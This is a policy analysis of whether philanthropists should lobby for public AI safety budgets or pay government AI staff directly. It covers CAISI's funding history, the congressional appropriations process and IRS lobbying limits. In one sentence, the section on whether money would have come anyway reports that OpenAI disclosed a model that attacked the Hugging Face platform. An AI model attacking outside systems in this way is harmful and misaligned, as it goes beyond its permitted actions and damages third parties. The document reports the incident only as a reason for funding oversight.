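# Lobbying for public AI safety budgets or paying government AI staff directly: how the two uses of philanthropy compare

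## What are the two options, and what do government AI offices lack?

Several governments now run offices that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Philanthropists who worry about AI safety would like these offices to have more technical skill. Their two main options are to lobby for public AI safety budgets or to pay government AI staff directly.

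A donor with $2 million could fund a campaign for a bigger public budget or pay for government AI experts directly. The campaign would employ analysts to work out what the office needs, people to brief congressional staff, and lobbyists to ask for more money in the next spending bill. If it succeeds, the Treasury pays for the experts, perhaps for many years. If it fails, the donor's money has produced little beyond briefing papers. With direct funding, the donor covers the experts' pay, usually through an intermediary, while they work in government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that one technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $2 million would pay for five or six people for one year.

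### What such an office does

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI. Nearly everything written about the office's budget uses the name CAISI. NIST lists the office's tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The office signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. It compares American models with foreign ones and looks for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones. It also writes guidance on measuring what AI systems can do and develops test methods with other parts of government, including the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

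Some of this is fairly routine advice. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a March 2026 agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration test models on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out AI tools before adopting them.

To test AI models, an office needs staff who can build the tests. A 2026 NIST vacancy notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, describes a job designing evaluations, running machine-learning experiments, maintaining the software behind them and explaining the findings to officials. IFP points out that a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it, so an evaluator has to experiment to find out what the model can do at its best. The evaluator then reads through hundreds of pages of the model's working to see whether it solved the problem, found the answer by brute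 force, or failed because the question was faulty. IFP's cost ratios for a well-funded CAISI imply that staff would take up roughly three-quarters of the budget and computing power about 7 per cent. Such staff are hard to find. NIST cited a "severe shortage of candidates" when it issued the vacancy under a special authority that lets it skip the usual ranking of applicants.

### Money, pay and authority

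People who say that CAISI is "under-resourced" may have any of three problems in mind, and the donor's two options treat them differently.

The most obvious shortage is money. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP estimated that the jobs the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives the office would cost $26 million a year for a bare-bones version and $84 million for a full one. IFP made this estimate to argue for a larger appropriation, though it explains its method. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who leads on the subject in the House, has said that the right figure is closer to $100 million, but that nobody can yet know exactly.

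The government also pays too little to compete with AI companies. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* notice of December 2025 lists a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist at CAISI. For comparable work, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* posting lists $320,000 to $850,000, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* posting lists $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity. These are advertised ranges and leave out federal benefits, but the top of the government's range is about $100,000 or more below the bottom of either company's. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

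If the pay scale stays the same, a bigger budget lets an office make more offers, but the best candidates will still turn them down. NIST can, however, pay above the ordinary ceiling for special senior scientific posts, and IFP's plan relies on these posts for team leaders.

Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, an organisation that recruits technologists for government, disputes that pay is the main obstacle to hiring them. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, a report on a conference of November 2026, she says that about 11,000 technologists have told her group they would like to serve. She asks whether agencies could hire a willing candidate within two months, because people take other jobs while they wait for paperwork and security checks. At the same event, the head of NobleReach, a nonprofit that connects technologists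 with public service, said that its first programme drew 250 applicants for 20 places and a later one drew 3,000 applicants. Both sets of numbers cover technologists in general, and NobleReach aims its recruiting at young people, so we can't infer from them whether someone with an offer from Anthropic would join. A few such people do join. For example, CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

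The third problem is authority, which money does the least to fix. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the office. (Transformer is a news outlet with a stake in the subject, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a leading backer of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.) CAISI seems to have run tests only days before the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. By Transformer's account, the tests had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders with influence over the president fought out among themselves.

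The White House removed CAISI's new director in April, after four days in the job, and in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the administration had asked the office to report informally to the White House. In early December NIST was inviting comments on a CAISI draft about how to measure the extra help an AI system gives its user, so the AP story overstated things when it said the office had stopped publishing research altogether.

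UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer judges that it has more influence across government, and notes that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. An office therefore also needs standing with decision-makers, and a statute can provide only part of that.

A budget campaign addresses the lack of money. It can also address the office's lack of authority if the campaigners ask Congress to write the office's duties into law. Paying staff directly addresses the pay gap and slow hiring but doesn't change the office's authority, because officials who ignore its findings will also ignore those of a privately paid expert.

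### How Congress provides money

Most discussion of "funding" for a US office confuses two kinds of law, authorizations and appropriations. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, explains the difference. An authorization sets up or continues an agency or programme and defines what it may do. It often specifies an amount for later spending but provides no money. An appropriation provides the money by letting an agency commit Treasury funds for stated purposes, usually within a stated period.

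Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House science committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. If the bill became law, the office would have a firmer legal footing, but it would get no extra money until an appropriations act provided it.

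The authorized amount still has some effect. If an authorization sets a limit, House rules treat any appropriation above it as unauthorized, which gives opponents a procedural ground for objecting. Congress can appropriate more anyway, but a low limit can make that harder later, so it matters whether the bill names $20 million or something closer to the $100 million that Obernolte proposed in an amendment and then withdrew.

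It is also easy to mistake an agency's total budget for one office's share. The House Appropriations Committee gives NIST's total for fiscal 2026 as $1.847 billion. CAISI's share appears in the explanatory statement, the text that accompanies a spending bill and divides up an agency's money. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. CAISI's share is therefore at most about half of one per cent of NIST's total, while the $55 million for the wider AI programme is a minimum.

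The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, treats such statements as informative but generally not legally binding unless the act itself refers to them. NIST's leaders also have considerable discretion over roughly 70 per cent of the agency's main research account, according to IFP. A campaign could therefore add $100 million to NIST's total without increasing CAISI's funding. It could also, in principle, persuade the agency's leaders to move money to CAISI without a new vote in Congress.

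### The organisations involved

How much lobbying a donor can fund through a US nonprofit depends on the nonprofit's tax status. A private foundation is a tax-exempt organisation under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code that gets its money from one or a few donors, and it pays heavy taxes on money it earmarks for lobbying. A public charity comes under the same section but has broad support, and it may lobby within limits. A 501(c)(4) organisation is an advocacy group that may lobby without limit, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

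A fellowship intermediary recruits experts, pays them or arranges their pay, and places them in public offices for a fixed term, as the Horizon Institute for Public Service does in AI policy. Most donors who choose direct payment use an intermediary because few can vet candidates or negotiate with an agency themselves.

A donor could combine the two options by paying now for advocacy to create a NIST foundation, which would provide a lawful way to pay experts later. Congress has created nonprofits, known as agency-related foundations, that each raise private money to support a single agency, but NIST has none. Langevin (2024) argues in *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation* that it should, partly to attract better talent, and reports that the foundations for the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have raised $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion, respectively,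 since they began. A bill called the EPIC Act would create one for NIST. IFP supports it but says CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work.

### Leverage and the counterfactual

Advocates of lobbying for public budgets base much of their argument on leverage, the amount of useful public money that each philanthropic dollar adds and that would not have come anyway. Leverage depends mostly on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the gift.

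Suppose the donor gives $2 million to a campaign, and the next year Congress raises an office's appropriation from $10 million to $20 million. If an alarming incident had already persuaded Congress to add $6 million, the campaign added only $4 million. Its leverage is then two public dollars for every private one, though it will be tempted to count the whole increase and report five. If a quarter of the $4 million goes to work with no bearing on safety, only $3 million is useful and the leverage falls to 1.5.

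This matters for CAISI because many people already want it to have more funding. Kratsios told Congress that it could use more resources, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have backed the $100 million amendment. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money for the office, as has the conservative America First Policy Institute in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy advocacy nonprofit, has urged lawmakers to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". A new campaign may therefore add little to what CAISI would have received anyway, or it may help turn this support into a larger appropriation. FedScoop noted that the $10 million CAISI received for fiscal 2026 was the same as in the previous two fiscal years.

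The same test applies to direct payment. A private stipend adds nothing if the expert would have taken the government job at the government salary. Since direct payment brings in no public money at first, its leverage in the strict sense is zero unless the agency later starts funding the post. It adds skilled people's time, so a fair comparison also has to estimate how much staff time the campaign's public dollars would buy.

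One argument for advocacy is that the government can easily afford the $84 million a year that IFP recommends, which is about the price of one F-35 fighter but far more than most donors could pay every year. Another is that Congress tends to renew a budget line once it exists, so the donor can then stop paying.

Those who prefer direct payment answer that it fills a government post, while a lobbying campaign might not. The donor can choose which skill to fund and doesn't have to wait for a spending bill. Fixed terms also suit potential recruits, who may accept what Kratsios called "tours of duty" even if they would never consider a career in government.

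## How does an AI office get its budget, and what have advocates won?

Advocates have asked Congress for more money for the US office every year since 2024, but the office has received about $10 million in every budget Congress has finished since then. The budget for fiscal 2027 shows how the process works. That fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, and Congress still had not settled the budget in early December.

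### From the agency's request to its spending plan

NIST starts work on a budget more than a year before the money is due. Gates, who runs the agency's budget office, and Szakal, who directs its policy and planning, describe the process in *NIST Budget Update* (2026). NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit the department's priorities. The department passes it to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which adjusts it to fit the president's priorities. The president then sends it to Congress. Budget cycles for different years overlap, so in June 2026 officials were still reviewing NIST's plan for spending its 2026 money while Congress worked on 2027 and the administration prepared 2028.

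Agencies keep their draft requests confidential, so outside groups have little to respond to at this stage. But these groups can still influence the policy documents that officials use to decide what to fund. NIST justified its 2027 request for CAISI by citing the AI Action Plan of July 2025, so helping to write CAISI into that plan was probably more useful at this stage than any letter about budgets.

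NIST asked for an extra $16 million for CAISI in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, with $11 million for testing new models quickly and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The money would create 34 posts, but only about a third of it would go to pay and benefits. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services and equipment.

The administration proposed to expand only one part of NIST, CAISI. It wanted to cut quantum science by 32 per cent and end federal support for a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers. NIST's total budget would fall from $1.847 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that drop comes from the end of funding for local projects that members of Congress had added for 2026 only. Excluding those projects, the cut would be 28 per cent.

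The House and Senate appropriations committees then each write a bill. Outside groups do most of their visible work at this stage. Members of Congress send the committees their own requests, and coalitions send letters. The three coalition letters on NIST's AI funding are all dated between 21 April and 15 May, which can be late. In 2026 the coalition wrote to the House committee on 21 April, and the committee had its report on the bill at the printer by 5 May (House Appropriations Committee, 2026).

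The House committee proposed $725 million for NIST's research programmes, which is $119 million below the 2026 level according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The proposal was also slightly below the White House's request, though the committee kept the manufacturing programme. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises that bill and lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for CAISI. Any such figure would be in the NIST chapter of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

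The House committee also had less money to divide among all the agencies in this bill, $77.3 billion compared with the Senate committee's $81.1 billion. Party leaders and committee chairs fight over those totals, and a campaign for a $10 million office has almost no influence on them.

Advocates' best chance is to change the wording of the explanatory statement. If they persuaded committee staff to replace "up to $10 million" for CAISI with "no less than $10 million", NIST would come under pressure to spend at least that much on the office.

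Negotiators from the two chambers then merge their bills. The merged bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and the president has to sign it. If Congress misses the deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies mostly at the previous year's level. A stopgap can include exceptions, known as anomalies, that give a named programme more. An office with strong backing can therefore get an increase before the full budget passes.

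After a bill becomes law, the agency still has to plan how to spend the money, and the executive branch reviews the plan. For fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST's AI programme $51 million, but NIST committed only $38.2 million that year. It expected to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, more than its new appropriation of $56 million. Advocates who stop work when the president signs the bill may therefore stop a year before the agency has used the money they won.

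Agencies also have limited room to move money between programmes. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* describes a rule in the 2026 package that bars them from shifting funds in a way that cuts a programme's money or staff by more than 5 per cent unless Congress agrees. The rule gives CAISI some protection against NIST's leaders moving its money elsewhere, but it also makes it harder for them to give CAISI a large sum from another programme.

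The White House can also hold money back by proposing to cancel it so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress acts, a tactic known as a pocket rescission. The law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) predicts that the Democrats who will lead the appropriations committees next year will insist on limits to pocket rescissions.

### The record since 2024

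The table shows what people asked for, what the president and the committees proposed, and what Congress enacted. The last row concerns an authorization.

| Fiscal year | Asked | Proposed | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Four senators: initial funding for the new institute | Included in the final spending bill | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | More than 80 organisations: an extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI work | Biden administration: the same $47.7 million. Senate committee: the full request. House: $83.5 million less than the request for NIST as a whole | Up to $10 million again, under a full-year stopgap |
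| 2026 | 24 organisations: the same $47.7 million | Trump administration: cuts to NIST | Up to $10 million for CAISI, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work |
| 2027 | 26 organisations: an increase, with no figure | Trump administration: $27 million or $28 million for CAISI and $854 million for NIST. House committee: $1.3 billion for NIST. Senate committee: $1.1 billion for NIST | Stopgap at roughly the 2026 level until 11 December 2026 |
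| 2027–2032 (authorization) | Obernolte: $100 million a year, in an amendment he withdrew | House science committee: $20 million a year | Not enacted |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute received its first $10 million soon after the Biden administration announced it in November 2023. Two Democratic and two Republican senators, including Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell, had written to the appropriations committee in support of the funding, according to the Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. NIST planned to use the money to hire people who could test and attack AI models, and to support a research centre and a consortium with industry. The institute got this money in the same year that Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, Robusto's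 memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The broadest campaign came in April 2024, when the Federation of American Scientists (2024), Americans for Responsible Innovation and three other groups organised a letter asking Congress to meet NIST's request for about $48 million more for AI work in fiscal 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union signed it. The Senate committee agreed to the full request, but the House proposal for NIST as a whole was $83.5 million less than the agency had asked for.

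Congress never reconciled the two. In March 2025 it passed a stopgap for the rest of the year, which kept the existing arrangement of up to $10 million. The agency, a Senate committee and much of the technology industry supported the campaign, but it won no increase for the institute, apparently for reasons that had little to do with AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) tried again in May with a letter to appropriators in the Republican-controlled Senate. The signatories, who included Anthropic, asked for the same $47.7 million. NIST had not yet submitted a budget under President Trump, so they used the amount it had requested under President Biden in March 2024.

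When the House passed the 2026 bill in January, MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* announced for Americans for Responsible Innovation that NIST's budget had risen from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, and mentioned the group's earlier letter. Those totals are right, but NIST's own accounts show that $663 million of the $690 million increase was for local projects that members of Congress had added. Without those projects, the budget rose by about $27 million, and funding for building maintenance and repair rose by more than that. The core laboratory programmes, which include AI, lost $13 million.

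NIST's AI budget line within those shrinking programmes grew from $51 million to $56 million. If the coalition deserves credit for the whole $5 million increase, it won about a tenth of what it asked for. The part set aside for CAISI did not change.

For 2027, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised another letter, this time to House appropriators. The signatories asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI but did not name a sum. IFP signed, but Anthropic, which had signed the year before, did not.

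### Why the published figures differ

Documents from 2026 give CAISI's current budget as either $10 million, the limit in the explanatory statement, or $11 million. In its submission, NIST calls $11 million the office's "existing base" and asks for another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal, however, told their audience that the increase was $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million.

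NIST does not explain the differences, but its tables suggest how they arose. The agency added $0.9 million for inflation to its AI programme before calculating the requested increase. If it credited all of that to CAISI, the $10 million becomes roughly $11 million, and the requested increase of just over $16 million brings the total to $27 million. Gates and Szakal seem to have calculated the increase from the base before the inflation adjustment but added it to the adjusted base, counting the $0.9 million twice. On this reading, the 2026 figure is $10 million and the 2027 request is $27 million.

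A second complication is that the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs, expects federal agencies to repay some or all of the money it gives them for technology projects. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the fund set a minimum repayment of 50 per cent for new projects in February 2024 and began to favour full repayment in May 2025.

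NIST's accounts for fiscal 2025 show a transfer of $4.3 million from the General Services Administration for "IT modernization". Neither the fund nor the AI institute appears in the entry. But according to the House Science Committee, Lofgren offered and then withdrew an amendment on appropriations and "reimbursement of loans" when the committee considered the CAISI bill in June 2026. That suggests the office, or NIST on its behalf, has a debt to repay.

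If the $4.3 million loan did go to the institute, adding it to the institute's appropriation gives more than $14 million for 2025, which is close to $15 million. The institute would have to repay the loan later, perhaps from the same $10 million a year. An advocate who treated the loan as a permanent increase would overstate the budget in the year of the loan and overlook the repayments afterwards.

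### A bill with more duties than money

Some advocates have sought a permanent legal basis for the office instead of focusing on its annual budget. Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would provide one. Before the science committee approved it, members added requirements that CAISI develop standards for AI agents, include research on how to explain what models do, and track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves.

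They added no money for this work. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment and another that would have removed the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the office could hire. Roll Call reported that the committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, told colleagues he supported a higher figure but did not want the question to endanger the bill. Obernolte said he expected to have a better idea of the right amount by the time the bill reached the House floor.

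The bill's $20 million a year is less than the $27 million the White House has requested for 2027. The advocates who sought a statute wanted to strengthen CAISI's budget, but if Congress passed the bill as it stands, it would give CAISI's critics a procedural objection to the increase the president requested.

The bill could also get caught up in a dispute over state AI laws. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have a draft that combines a legal basis for CAISI with rules for advanced AI models and a provision overriding many state AI laws. Many people who would vote for a testing office would oppose that provision. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

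### The December deadline and the new Congress

Congress had enacted none of the 12 annual spending bills for 2027 by 30 November. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap that Trump signed on 2 September runs out on 11 December, and another seems likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator and one of the four senators behind CAISI's first $10 million, expected the next one to last until February or March, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

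A long stopgap could delay hiring at CAISI. At the 2026 rate, the office gets about $2 million for the ten weeks to 11 December. The White House has suggested an extension to 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. In its request, NIST assumed that the 34 new employees would work, on average, for three-quarters of the year. If the money arrives in April and hiring takes months, most of them would start near the end of the fiscal year or after it.

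CAISI could get an increase sooner through an anomaly. The White House has sent Congress a list of anomalies it wants. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* mentions missile defence, NASA's Moon programme and the rules on hemp products, and other reports add submarines and wildfires. None of these reports mentions CAISI, even though the administration's regular request was for more than twice the office's current budget.

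Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Patty Murray is set to lead the Senate appropriations committee, and Rosa DeLauro is in line to lead the House one. Murray has argued for a short stopgap funding bill so that the new majority can write the final bills. DeLauro has called nearly all the House committee's bills "deeply flawed".

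The change probably helps NIST as a whole, because Murray celebrated the rejection of the administration's science cuts for 2026. Its effect on CAISI is less clear. Lofgren would normally become chair of the science committee, but that committee does not control appropriations, and Democrats will also need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Unusually, both sides have said they want to give CAISI more money, so it could gain even if they agree on little else. But any increase could be delayed while they argue about the war in Iran, which some Democrats want to restrict through the next stopgap funding bill.

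### Would the money have come anyway?

In the budgets Congress has finished, the institute would probably have received the same money without the advocates. The four senators had secured the first $10 million before the coalition sent its April 2024 letter, in which the signatories complained about cuts in the budget that had just passed. Advocates may have worked with the senators in private earlier, and such work rarely leaves a public record. But the administration had just created the institute, and senators from both parties wanted to fund it. The coalition's first public request then produced no increase.

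The 2026 result is harder to judge because Congress had to decide whether to accept the cuts Trump wanted. The signatories of the 2025 letter noted that his outline budget did not mention NIST's AI work. They could plausibly argue that visible support from companies and from groups across the political spectrum saved an office that Biden's administration had founded.

There are two reasons to doubt that the letter about AI made much difference. First, the administration gave CAISI new jobs in its AI Action Plan in July 2025, so it had its own reasons to keep the office. Second, Congress rejected the cuts to science agencies in general, so NIST would probably have kept most of its money without the letter. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that Congress refused to cut the National Science Foundation by 57 per cent and NASA by 24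 per cent, and made only small reductions to both.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobbied for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on advanced chips. The bureau's budget rose by 25 per cent to $235 million in 2026, and the Senate committee has proposed $414 million for 2027. The group asked for more money for the AI office in the same period, but the office didn't get it. Congress seems to have cared more about chip smuggling than about testing models. The group's lobbying may have helped the bureau, but it wasn't enough to raise a budget that lawmakers considered less urgent.

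The increase proposed for 2027 has many possible causes that would have put pressure on Congress even without philanthropic money. The White House requested it, and its science director publicly defended giving the office more resources. OpenAI also asked for more. According to FedScoop, Obernolte said at the July hearing that OpenAI's disclosure that week of a model that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face showed how urgent CAISI's work was. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choices.

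If Congress gives CAISI $27 million, a campaign can't reasonably claim credit for the extra $17 million, because the president had requested the same total. Better evidence of influence would be a final figure well above his request, or an explanatory statement that changed the amount from a maximum to a minimum. Testimony from committee staff that they had used a group's cost estimate or draft wording would also help. A donor could ask a campaign to name in advance which of these results it expects to achieve.

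Babin, Lofgren and Obernolte all wanted a higher authorization, but Obernolte withdrew the $100 million amendment because he could not show that the figure was correct. Work like IFP's costing of CAISI's tasks could settle how much the office needs. The coalition's letter of April 2026 asked for more money without saying how much. Congress has already heard from many people who favour a bigger budget, so another letter of support would probably add little, but a detailed estimate that appropriators trust could help a great deal.

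### Australia and Canada

Advocates in Australia and Canada face a shorter process because the cabinet writes the budget and can normally get it through parliament. A campaign mostly has to persuade ministers and their officials. Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute in its April 2024 budget and launched the institute that November. That is about C$10 million a year, less than CAISI gets, but the institute did not have to win its funding again each year.

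Australia's government announced an AI safety institute in November 2025 and committed about A$30 million to it. Australian campaigners had called for one, but ministers already had a diplomatic reason to act, because Australia had joined Canada and others in a statement supporting such institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

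## How much lobbying may charities and foundations pay for?

A US public charity that spends $5 million a year may use up to $400,000 of that for lobbying if it has filed a short form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Private foundations may support charities that lobby, within rules on how they give the money. The tax definition of lobbying excludes much of what a budget campaign does, including most of its research.

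### What counts as lobbying

The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, gives the current definitions in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. These apply to charities that choose the fixed spending limits explained below, and almost the same definitions apply to private foundations.

A charity lobbies directly when it contacts a legislator or legislative staff, refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Contact with an executive official who helps shape legislation also counts, but only if the main purpose is to influence that legislation. "Specific legislation" includes proposals not yet introduced as bills.

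Grassroots lobbying is a message to the public that refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act. Encouragement includes telling readers to write to their senators, giving them a postcard to sign, or naming the committee members who are undecided. A newsletter that praises a bill without such encouragement usually doesn't count as lobbying. But in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill, a paid advertisement in the mass media can count even if it doesn't ask anyone to act.

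Asking Congress for money is lobbying, because an appropriation is a law. The regulations include an example of a mass mailing that encourages readers to ask Congress for "increased appropriations" to build the B-1 bomber. The mailing counts as grassroots lobbying even though the example mentions no bill number or sum. By the same reasoning, the coalition letters to appropriators about NIST's AI work, including the 2026 letter that gave no figure, would be direct lobbying for any charity that signed them.

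The regulations treat some requests to executive agencies more leniently. In one example, an organisation proposes that a park authority buy a piece of land. This isn't lobbying, even though the authority will eventually have to ask the legislature for money. But it is lobbying if the organisation gives the authority a proposed budget to submit to the legislature, or tries to persuade an official to promote the appropriation.

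A charity can therefore urge NIST to test more models or hire more engineers without using any of its lobbying allowance. It can also ask NIST's leaders to move existing money to CAISI, since that needs no new law. Asking the Commerce Department to seek a larger appropriation for CAISI is much closer to lobbying. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale gives a similar example in *Private Foundation Grants to Public Charities Engaged in Advocacy on Environmental Issues*. Discussing proposed clean air regulations with a senior environmental official isn't lobbying, but asking the same official to testify to Congress in favour of reauthorising the Clean Air Act is. A cautious charity would count as lobbying the cost of any meeting where it asks officials to seek more money from Congress.

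### The limits for public charities

Unless a charity chooses otherwise, it must follow a vague rule that lobbying may be "no substantial part" of its activities. The IRS decides case by case, considering the money spent and the time given by paid staff and volunteers. Courts have used different measures. Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying* (2026) cites *Haswell v. United States* (1974) as a case decided on the share of spending and *Seasongood v. Commissioner* (1955) as one decided on the share of activities. In *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021), the Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy, mentions a 1950s court decision that referred to 5 per cent of an organisation's "time and effort", but the IRS has never adopted that figure as a safe limit.

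A charity that lobbies too much under this rule can lose its tax exemption after a single year. It then owes tax on its income and a further 5 per cent of what it spent on lobbying. Managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe another 5 per cent.

Congress created an alternative in 1976, partly because of concerns about this vagueness. Under section 501(h) of the tax code, a charity can choose a limit based on its annual spending. The limit is 20 per cent of the first $500,000, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. No more than a quarter of the limit may go on grassroots lobbying. The table shows the limits for charities of different sizes.

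| Annual spending | Lobbying limit | Maximum for grassroots lobbying | Limit as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | $175,000 | $43,750 | 17.5% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | $56,250 | 15% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 2% |

For the $5 million charity, the first $1.5 million of spending allows $225,000 of lobbying. The other $3.5 million adds 5 per cent of that amount, or $175,000, for a total of $400,000. The calculation leaves out the cost of a separate fundraising unit, so a charity with a large one gets a slightly lower limit.

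Small charities may spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity can't get round this by splitting into several charities that it controls, because the U.S. *Internal Revenue Code* applies one limit to the whole group if one member can decide the others' positions on legislation. The $1 million maximum dates from 1976 and does not rise with inflation. Political Law Briefing listed the same amounts in June 2026.

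The grassroots limit should matter little to a campaign for CAISI, because the campaign needs to persuade only a small number of appropriators and their staff. The $5 million charity could spend its whole $400,000 on lobbying them directly. That sum would have to cover the preparation of lobbying materials and a share of office overheads, as well as lobbyists' time.

If the charity spent $500,000, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the extra $100,000, or $25,000. It would not lose its tax exemption over one such year, but according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that lobbies excessively over a four-year period may lose it.

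A charity can choose these limits by filing Form 5768 at any time during the tax year, and the choice stays in force until the charity revokes it. Churches and private foundations can't make this choice. Most charities that plan to lobby for public money have good reason to file, because it gives them a known limit that counts only spending. If AI researchers volunteer to visit congressional offices at their own expense, their time doesn't count toward the charity's limit, although the cost of recruiting and training them can.

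### Research, requested advice and self-defence

A charity can also do a good deal of work on legislation without using its allowance. The most useful exception for a budget campaign covers "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Such a study may take a side, and even conclude that Congress should pass a particular bill, if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to make up their own minds. The charity must also make the study available to people on both sides of the issue.

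The regulations use studies of pesticides to show the limits of this exception. A report that covers the advantages and disadvantages of pesticides qualifies even if it calls for prompt regulation, but a "fact sheet" that leaves out the contrary evidence doesn't. A balanced study can name the undecided senators on the committee, but it loses the exception if it tells readers to write to them.

A charity can also lose the exception by how it later uses a study. Suppose it spends $5,000 on a balanced report intended mainly for a lobbying campaign, then mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact Congress. The cost of the report then counts as grassroots lobbying, along with the cost of the mailing. If the charity had first sent the report to universities and newspapers in the normal way, only the mailing would count. The rule covers only research paid for in the six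 months before the report is used in the campaign. It also applies only to grassroots campaigns, so later taking a qualifying report to a meeting with committee staff doesn't turn the cost of the research into lobbying.

This exception could cover the kind of detailed cost estimate that Obernolte lacked when he withdrew his $100 million amendment. A charity could spend most of its money on producing and publishing the estimate, then use a much smaller lobbying budget to present it to appropriators.

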